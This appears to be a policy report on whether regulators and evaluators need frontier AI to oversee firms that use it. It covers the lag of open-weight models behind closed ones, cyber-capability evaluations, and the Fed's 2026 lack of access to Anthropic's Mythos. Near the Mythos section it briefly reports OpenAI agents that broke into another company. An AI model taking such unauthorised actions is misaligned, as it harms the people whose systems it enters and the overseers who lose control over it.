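# Do Independent Overseers Need Frontier AI to Oversee Those Who Use It?

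## What choice do overseers face when the firms they oversee use frontier AI?

An overseer is a body that checks the conduct of a company, the overseen firm, and does not answer to it. Bank supervisors, tax authorities, drug regulators, auditors and outside evaluators of AI models are all overseers. Both overseers and overseen firms now use AI. Over 85% of the banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises use AI of some kind, according to *Encouraging innovation, managing risks*, a 2026 speech by Montagner, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board. Regulators use AI to monitor exposures and communications in financial markets, according to *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026).

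The strongest AI models come from a handful of companies. An overseer that wants to use one usually has to rent it, which makes the overseer dependent on a company that may be the firm it oversees or that firm's supplier. It can avoid much of that dependence by running a weaker model on its own computers. People disagree about how much weaker that model would be and how much the difference matters.

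### Models, and how an overseer gets one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The public frontier consists of the frontier models that developers have released, and the internal frontier consists of those they have built but not released.

Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, only through its developer or a host that the developer has licensed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training) and run the model themselves. Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular open-weight family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. An open-weight model could in principle be a frontier model, since "frontier" describes a model's ability rather than its availability, but at present the best models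 are closed and the open-weight ones are some months behind.

The simplest way for an overseer to get AI is through the developer's own service. The overseer always has a current model and needs no special hardware, but everything its staff type passes through the developer's systems, and the developer can change the model or cut off the account.

A licensed host is a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that runs another company's closed model in its own data centres. Some hosts keep separate, more secure environments for government work. If an overseer uses a model through a host, the overseer's questions may never reach the developer, but they do reach the host. The overseer can use the model this way only as long as the licence lasts.

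The remaining option is to run the model's weights on the overseer's own machines. Nobody can recall a copy the overseer already holds, and the overseer's questions stay on its premises. But the overseer has to buy the hardware and employ people who can run it, and it is limited to the models it can obtain in this form. Some developers will also install their models on a customer's servers under contract. La Poste Groupe's *La Banque Postale signs a strategic partnership with Mistral AI* (2026) announced such an agreement between the French bank La Banque Postale and the developer Mistral.

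### What "independent" means here

Independence has three parts, and an overseer can have one without the others.

Independence of supply means that nobody else, including the overseen firm and its supplier, can withdraw or alter the overseer's tool. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI, Anthropic found it simpler to suspend them for every customer. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few overseers can have relied on it yet, but a supervisor in Frankfurt or London that did would have lost its tool overnight because of a dispute it had no part in.

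Confidentiality means that the overseen firm and its supplier cannot see what the overseer asks. If a supervisor asks a model to look for signs of hidden losses in one bank's accounts, anyone who reads the question learns what the supervisor suspects. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, deals with this by forbidding staff to put sensitive taxpayer data into generative AI tools, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The rule protects taxpayers, but it also prevents staff from using these tools on many of the files where they might be most useful.

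Independence of judgement means that the overseer's tool does not share the errors of the system it checks or favour that system's interests. In *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, another speech from the ECB's Supervisory Board, Machado (2025) warned of "AI talking to AI". Banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to supervisors, who increasingly use AI to review it, so fluent text on both sides could hide the real risks. Machado recommends sampling the raw data, comparing the bank's account with independent indicators, and questioning anything that looks too neat.

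The danger is presumably greater if both sides use the same model, since a model may well overlook mistakes in a draft that the same model wrote. This is plausible in banking, where, as Montagner noted, generative models often come from a few large providers outside the EU. A supervisor that downloads an open-weight model and runs it in-house has a secure supply and keeps its questions private, but it may still be using the same model as the bank.

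### Two jobs, and two kinds of access

Overseeing AI developers raises different problems from overseeing ordinary firms that use AI, though people often discuss the two as one job.

An overseer of AI developers, such as the EU's AI Office, examines the companies that make the best AI tools. If it rents a tool from one of these companies, the company controls the supply, may be able to see the overseer's questions, and has trained the model that the overseer will use to evaluate it. The company may also be using a more advanced model internally that the overseer cannot rent.

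A bank supervisor is in an easier position because it can often rent the same model the bank uses from the same supplier, and the bank, which did not make the model, cannot cut off the supervisor's access. The supplier is not quite neutral, since the bank is its customer and the supervisor may be asking whether the supplier's product has gone wrong. The supervisor may also end up overseeing the supplier, because EU financial law now includes a framework for overseeing technology companies on which many banks depend.

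The word "access" causes a second confusion. Access to study is permission to test a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves, while access to use is permission to use it for the overseer's own tasks, such as reading contracts or looking for odd patterns in trades. An evaluator might spend two weeks testing an unreleased model and then write the report with the help of an older one, because the permission covered only the tests. A tax inspector may use a commercial assistant all day without any right to examine the underlying model.

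Law and policy have mostly dealt with overseers' access to frontier models for study. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act allow the AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, if necessary through independent experts. But RUSI found no shared understanding of what "adequate" access for outside evaluators means, and reported that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. Overseers' access to the models for their own use has had less attention, although in 2026 the Federal Reserve lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model while banks had it.

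### What regulators run today

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the best-documented case. On 2 June 2025 it launched Elsa, an assistant that summarises reports of side effects, helps to review plans for clinical trials and picks out priority targets for inspection. The consultancy Deloitte built it on Claude, and it ran with a licensed host, in the part of Amazon's cloud that serves government. (An account from May 2026, Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, places the original Elsa in Google's cloud. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), which gave the FDA's own description at the launch, is more likely to be right.)

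On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The FDA moved its AI tool, Elsa, to Gemini. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, argued that this involved much more than swapping models, because Deloitte had tuned Elsa's prompts and document search to Claude's behaviour. They also said that if Elsa analysed a drug application partly with one model and partly with the other, the inconsistencies might give the applicant grounds to challenge the decision in court. Chew and Yang, who advise drug companies, wrote two weeks after the order, and these were predictions. The switch did not stop the project. By 6 May the FDA had released Elsa 4.0, which can search across more than 40 formerly separate data systems. But the order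 shows that an overseer can lose access to a model without any action by the firms it oversees. No drug company was involved, and Anthropic did not withdraw the model.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the rollout began in October 2025 with a plan for 32,000 licences that year. *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (Horton, 2026) puts the total at 29,000 by the following April. HMRC is more permissive than the IRS and wants staff to use AI at "Official Sensitive" level, a marking for government information that needs extra care. Officials see a role for generative AI in summarising complex compliance cases, with a human expert signing off every decision. Microsoft's account of the project, *How HMRC is building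 a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK* (Wall, 2026), does not name the underlying model. Agencies commonly buy products in which the supplier chooses the model.

The ECB has built several tools for its bank supervisors. Athena searches and summarises millions of pages of documents. Heimdall translates, where necessary, the questionnaires that banks submit about proposed managers and highlights passages that deserve attention. Delphi combines market indicators with social media to give early warning of trouble at a bank. In a speech, Machado described all three as in use by October 2025 but did not name any model or supplier, so outsiders cannot tell from the speech whether the tools run on closed or open weights.

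France has been more specific. In an agreement published by the French Ministry of the Economy (2025), the state's digital directorate committed to providing an assistant built on Mistral Medium V3 (a commercial model from a French developer) or a later version by the end of 2025. The clause concerns civil servants' efficiency, not tax inspection.

These are large and wealthy agencies. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) reports a broader survey of 42 financial authorities, carried out for the Bank for International Settlements in early 2025, though that is old by the standards of this field. Thirty-two of the authorities were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 were already using it. For basic document work, they relied heavily on public tools (ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Perplexity). DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but Prenio does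 not record whether anyone ran them in-house. Only one authority had an application that its supervisors needed to complete a supervisory process. For the rest, AI was an optional aid, and losing it would have been only an inconvenience.

### Equal tools, or other strengths?

Some argue that an overseer with weaker tools cannot follow what it oversees. Machado argues more modestly that algorithmic trading, AI-driven fraud and cyberattacks are making finance more complex, and that supervisors who adopt AI at least "stand a chance of keeping pace". In a stronger version of the argument, a bank uses a frontier model to produce 10,000 pages of documentation, and page 40 contradicts page 9,000. A weak model might miss the contradiction where a strong one might catch it. The bank could also test its draft on the weak model and revise it until the model flagged nothing. The concern is greater when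 overseeing AI developers, since RUSI found that evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated.

Poor tools also create problems. An FDA official complained to Regulatory Focus (2025) that Elsa had public data only up to April 2024 when it launched, and Athni notes that early versions invented studies. A reviewer who has to check every citation by hand may be no better off than without the tool.

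The other side answers that an overseer's strength comes from its powers, not its software. Wills writes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that a supervisor, unlike a rival or customer, can read internal documents, interview employees at every level, sit in on meetings, and delay a product if the answers are bad. Governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines this way, although the companies know more than the officials do. An overseer with these powers can ask for evidence in a form it can check.

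Some evidence is easy to check once somebody has found it. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) used language models to compare the prospectuses of a type of bank bond with the capital rules that govern it. These bonds are designed to absorb losses when the bank is in trouble. The models rank possible divergences, and a supervisor then compares each rule with the corresponding clause. On anonymised documents from Credit Suisse and Yes Bank, the procedure recovered differences that later mattered in disputes over who bore the losses. Both cases were already notorious, and two cases cannot show how many divergences the method would miss elsewhere. But they do show that AI can help by locating the relevant passages for a supervisor to check.

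This side can also argue that the lack of a frontier model seldom holds overseers back. Prenio's respondents most often cited outdated computer systems, data security and a lack of technical skills as obstacles, though many also mentioned access to the technology itself. GAO, Congress's audit office, similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that after staff cuts the IRS had too few skilled people to support or develop its AI tools. A frontier model would not have fixed that shortage. HMRC did not need one for the £8 billion benefit that it estimates it gained over a couple of years from machine learning and other older techniques.

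Another objection is that using a developer's tool compromises the overseer. Wills worries about capture, in which regulators become too deferential to the industry they regulate, and attributes the risk to the industry's higher pay and greater expertise. Dependence on the industry's software could plausibly add to that risk. An agency that relies on a developer's model for its daily casework has a reason to avoid a fight with that developer, even if nobody makes a threat.

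Both sides' arguments have limits. Legal powers can get an overseer documents, but somebody or something still has to read them, and Wills makes technical expertise a condition of good supervision. A frontier model cannot analyse records that the overseer has no right to demand. The real dispute is about violations that leave no obvious trace, which an overseer might miss even with all the relevant evidence. If a competent official with a modest tool and the power to ask follow-up questions can usually find these violations, most overseers do not need frontier AI. If only a model as strong as the firm's own can find them, most overseers do need it, and those who oversee AI developers are in the worst position, because they would have to borrow the model from the company they are investigating.

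## How far behind the frontier are the models an overseer can run itself?

An overseer that runs a model on its own machines usually has to pick an open-weight one. The best of these do about as well as the best closed models did three to eight months earlier, and estimates of this lag vary with who measures it and how. An overseer can't work out from the lag alone how many problems its tool will miss. That depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between two models on the same date, which can grow while the lag stays the same. Most overseers will also use older models than these estimates suggest, because they take time to install a model and then keep it for a while.

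### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. Epoch AI had published a similar analysis in October 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity-only version of the index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced the result that October.

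Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI uses a method from school testing. It treats the models as students and uses all their answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It then looks for the closed model with the most similar score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the method to another Chinese model.

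The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) used new simulations with stronger defences.

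Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an independent evaluator, to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted how many days earlier a public closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

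| Date | Source | Open-weight model | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best available since January 2023 | General index | 3 months on average |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| 29 May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Best available since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields | 6 months |
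| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attack simulations | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Best available | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General index | 93 days |
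| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo (US) | General index | 177 days |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New attack simulations | About 5 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four. On cyber tasks, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July figure was an improvement for open models. In December it wrote that the gap had "broadly held".

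### Why the measurements differ

DeepSeek also tested V4 Pro and rated it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included two tests that developers could not easily train on. On the first, a private test called PortBench in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the second, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, they scored 46% and 79%. But on three published mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5.

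Training on published questions, deliberate or accidental, probably explains part of this but can't explain all of it. V4 Pro also did badly on a public collection of hacking puzzles (32% against 71%), and current models find the mathematics contests so easy that the results could hardly reveal a gap. Still, the pattern recurred with GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A supervisor's confidential files are more like the unpublished tests, since no developer has trained a model on them, so the longer lags are the safer guide for an overseer.

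The gap also depends on the length of the task. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. AISI's main simulation is a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been a frontier model for cyber work even when it was new. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of the task.

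Long documents may pose a similar problem. Mozilla cites a test in which models must find several planted passages in a text of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The task is close to the case of the bank whose documents contradict each other on pages 40 and 9,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%, a much larger gap than one would expect from a general index.

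An overseer should also check what an index covers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was only 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's general index. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published the same month, found the model far from the frontier. In the 32-step simulation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. In 41 exercises on attacking a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

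None of these indices measures supervisory work such as reading loan files. The closest test is probably one of professional knowledge work that Mozilla reports, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. The difference between two Elo scores gives the odds that one side wins, and on the usual scale, 92 points mean that Fable 5's work would win about 63% of comparisons. That is a real advantage, but an overseer using Kimi K3 would often get work that is just as good.

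Even with one index and one set of scores, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and they counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If they had required a higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months instead of four. The lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because closed models improve in jumps. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) stands at 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5 (November 2025). Its lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5, which it had overtaken, or five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not yet caught, and either number is defensible.

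The government tests may overstate the gap for an overseer that would otherwise rent access to a closed model. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the strongest closed models with their system-level safeguards off, to see the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on and refuse some cyber tasks. The safeguards presumably make little difference for reading accounts or contracts.

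### What each task costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, sometimes much cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models at the developers' list prices, on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The second comparison overstates the price advantage of open models, both because Opus 4.5 is expensive and because DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026. The price of output went up between 2.3 and 4.6 times, according to Mozilla. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An overseer satisfied with this level of ability can therefore rent a closed model for a similar price, so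 its reason for running open weights would have to be independence.

List prices are also a poor guide to what self-hosting costs, because they are what a developer charges for its own service. An overseer that runs the model itself pays for machines and staff even when nobody is using the model. A small agency with a few dozen users might well pay more per task than the list price of a closed model.

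Spending affects the measured lag too. CAISI gave every model the same token budget, so the cheaper models spent less money. With equal dollar budgets, they could have made more attempts, though it is unclear how much that would help. When AISI raised the budget for its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. In the long simulation, GLM-5.2 stalled even with a limit of 100 million tokens.

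### What the gap means for a single task

On the scale CAISI used in May, every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)).

Suppose V4 Pro solves a certain kind of task half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, and it succeeds 12.5 times out of 13.5, or about 93% of the time. (In its July reports CAISI described the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points. That makes the factor about 14, and the answer still rounds to 93%.) The same factor has different effects on easier and harder tasks:

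| V4 Pro solves | GPT-5.5 solves | V4 Pro fails, per 100 tasks | GPT-5.5 fails, per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 90 | 42 |
| 50% | 93% | 50 | 7 |
| 90% | 99% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 |

On easy tasks, the weaker model fails about ten times as often as the stronger one, but still rarely. On hard tasks, it fails most of the time, though the stronger model also fails often. The absolute gap in failure rates is largest on tasks of medium difficulty, which the weaker model can do only sometimes.

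These figures are based on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true. V4 Pro nearly equals GPT-5.5 at contest mathematics but is far behind it at abstract puzzles. The factor of 12.5 also applies to individual tasks. Benchmark averages differ by less, because they include tasks that both models do easily and tasks that neither can do. On PortBench, for example, scores of 78% and 44% give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The tasks include fixing software and answering science questions, so the percentages are not detection rates for fraud or misreporting.

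The gap also depends on which model V4 Pro is compared with. Opus 4.6, which was about three months old at the time, scored 999. Its odds of solving a given task were three times V4 Pro's, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 solves it 75% of the time. A supervisor whose banks use models a few months behind the frontier faces roughly this smaller gap.

### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

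The capability gap is roughly the time lag multiplied by the speed of progress at the frontier, so the same lag means a larger gap when progress is faster.

Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A six-month lag is therefore a gap of 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. Edwards and Emberson measured the gap directly and found an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is close to the faster-rate figure. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

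Progress may now be speeding up again. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the faster rate, the same delay produces a larger gap in loss. A competitor exactly four months behind OpenAI would have had a loss about 0.007 higher under the old trend and about 0.052 higher under the new one.

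This does not mean that open models are seven times further behind in anything an overseer would notice. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Those gains can be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued for a less dramatic explanation of the new trend, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and was now catching up all at once.

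The evidence from broader measures is mixed. Epoch's index shows no break like the one in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report about a METR research note. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the same index in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. One model isn't enough to establish a new trend, and a modest acceleration seems more likely than a sevenfold one.

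Even a modest acceleration in AI progress would widen the capability gap if the lag stayed the same. In CAISI's data, the best closed models took about eight months to climb the 460 points from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's. If progress doubled in speed and open models stayed eight months behind, the gap would be 920 points, and the stronger model's odds of solving a given task would be more than 150 times the weaker model's. The stronger model would almost never fail at a task that the weaker model solved half the time, and it would have about a 95% chance of solving one that the weaker model solved one time in ten. Open developers might also speed up, which would shorten the lag and offset some of the increase.

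### Which open-weight model can an overseer actually run?

The headline figures are for the single best open-weight model, and many overseers could not or would not run it.

Hardware is one obstacle. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index on 1 September 2026. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind. An agency with a small hardware budget therefore loses much more capability because of its hardware than because of the gap between open and closed models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

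The model's country of origin can matter just as much. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the leading US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An overseer that will not run a Chinese model, for security or political reasons, is therefore about six months behind instead of three.

### Delays that the headline figures leave out

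All of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could test, so they leave out any better models that developers keep internal. Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate is probably too low whenever a developer is holding back a better model, and Raschka makes the same point. OpenAI's loss data includes one unreleased model, which Mowshowitz noted is visibly ahead of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest release. Outsiders can't say how many months of progress that lead represents, because they can't run their benchmarks on the model.

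The importance of the internal frontier, meaning the models developers have but haven't released, depends on whom the overseer oversees. Most banks can only use what developers sell them, so a bank supervisor can largely ignore unreleased models. The EU's AI Office has to consider them because it oversees the developers, and a developer could prepare its safety documents with a model that no outsider has seen. The true lag would then be the published lag plus the time the developer has had that model.

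The overseer's own slowness adds a further delay, which is likely to be the largest. A downloaded model stays the same while the frontier advances. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, solely because 29 days had passed.

Public bodies rarely install software on the day it is released. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the share of open models that reached production was 12 percentage points lower than the share of closed ones, which suggests that open models are harder to put to work. Respondents most often named the cost of computing (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%) as obstacles. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Rented tools can also be out of date, as the FDA's Elsa was when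 it launched with public data that was 14 months old, but the supplier of a rented model can do most of the updating.

A model's average lag while an overseer uses it is roughly its lag at release, plus the time the overseer takes to install it, plus half the time it stays in use. If an agency downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release, spent six months on testing and approval, and then used it for a year, the model would be about 8 months behind the frontier at the start of that year and about 20 months behind at the end, for an average of 14. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that is a gap of about 16 points, twice the gap Edwards and Emberson found between the best open and closed models. An agency that needed only one month for approval and changed models every three months would average less than five months behind, if each new model was as close to the frontier at release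 as Kimi was.

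## What happened in 2026 when banks had a frontier model and their supervisors did not?

In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises many of America's banks, warned bank chiefs about a new AI model that was very good at breaking into computer systems. JPMorgan Chase already had the model, but the Fed did not and was still asking for access in mid-July.

The model was wanted for finding weaknesses in the Fed's own systems, though, and press accounts identify no bank that exploited the Fed's lack of access. So the case is better evidence of how overseers get shut out than of how much supervision suffers when they are. A second case from the same summer is more informative about supervision. METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company, and it could not have reviewed the evidence in time without a strong model.

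### How the Fed went without Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software before other developers had similar models. CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that there were roughly 50 of these organisations, of which Anthropic named only a handful, including Amazon, Apple, Google and JPMorgan.

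On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they included the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, as CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* also reported. JPMorgan was the only one of these banks that Anthropic had named as a user of Mythos. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. They presumably relied on what others had told them about the model. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, according to a source quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

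On 21 April, Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to succeed Powell as Fed chair, told the Senate Banking Committee that the Fed should be forward-looking about models like Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). Warsh was Fed chair when he returned to the committee on 15 July, and Senator Jack Reed asked him about Mythos. He replied that the Fed was "not the deciders as to who has access" and that he had been asking authorities across the government for access. He wanted a whole range of new models for the Fed and other institutions so that they could find and patch their vulnerabilities.

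By then the Fed had gone 14 weeks without the model. During that wait, the number of organisations with access had roughly quadrupled, as Anthropic had added more than 150 in 15 countries to Glasswing in June. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that month that a growing list of financial firms had Mythos and that financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier models. The government also controlled access, and its export-control order interrupted the availability of a newer version, Mythos 5, for part of June.

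As of its 21 July report, CNBC could not establish whether the Fed had gained access since the hearing, and the Fed declined to comment. The gap may have ended that week or lasted much longer. The Fed was still worried about AI in November, when Warsh had staff preparing for outcomes that ranged from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*.

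### Which other authorities had access?

Parts of the US government had Mythos all along. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it by 21 April, and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The NSA's parent department, the Pentagon, had nonetheless declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA, the agency that helps banks and power plants defend their networks, had received only a briefing. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not tell whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

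The Treasury was in the same position as the Fed. Semafor reported on 14 April that the Treasury was seeking access to look for vulnerabilities, and a week later it was still negotiating. The national cyber director was negotiating on behalf of other civilian agencies. So one agency could use the model and another could study it, but the bodies that deal with banks every day could do neither.

Canada's authorities responded quickly with the powers they already had. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. On 29 April the bank supervisor, OSFI, emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers. It warned that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" and set out good practice for finding and fixing flaws faster. *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes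 the email, which the government released with parts blacked out. OSFI could have written this warning without the model, because Anthropic had already published examples of what Mythos could do.

Britain's AISI tested Mythos directly, and the Bank of England planned to ask bank and insurance executives how they were preparing. The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered the Commission its security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being pressed. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but could not yet say whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department would get the model. He also avoided a question about whether the Commission had formally asked for Mythos. Although the AI Office had a legal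 right to evaluate models, the Commission was relying on the developers' goodwill in these talks.

By October, bank supervisors in the US and Europe were pressing banks harder about AI. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators, including the Fed, were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pushing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. Supervisors can do all of this without a frontier model, but they may struggle to tell whether the banks' answers are true without one.

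### Did the gap harm supervision?

Warsh's request was about defence. The Fed runs payment systems that banks use to settle with each other, so a flaw in its software could hurt all of them at once. It needed Mythos for the same reason JPMorgan did. Its case for access didn't depend on its role as a supervisor, and a power company would have had much the same case.

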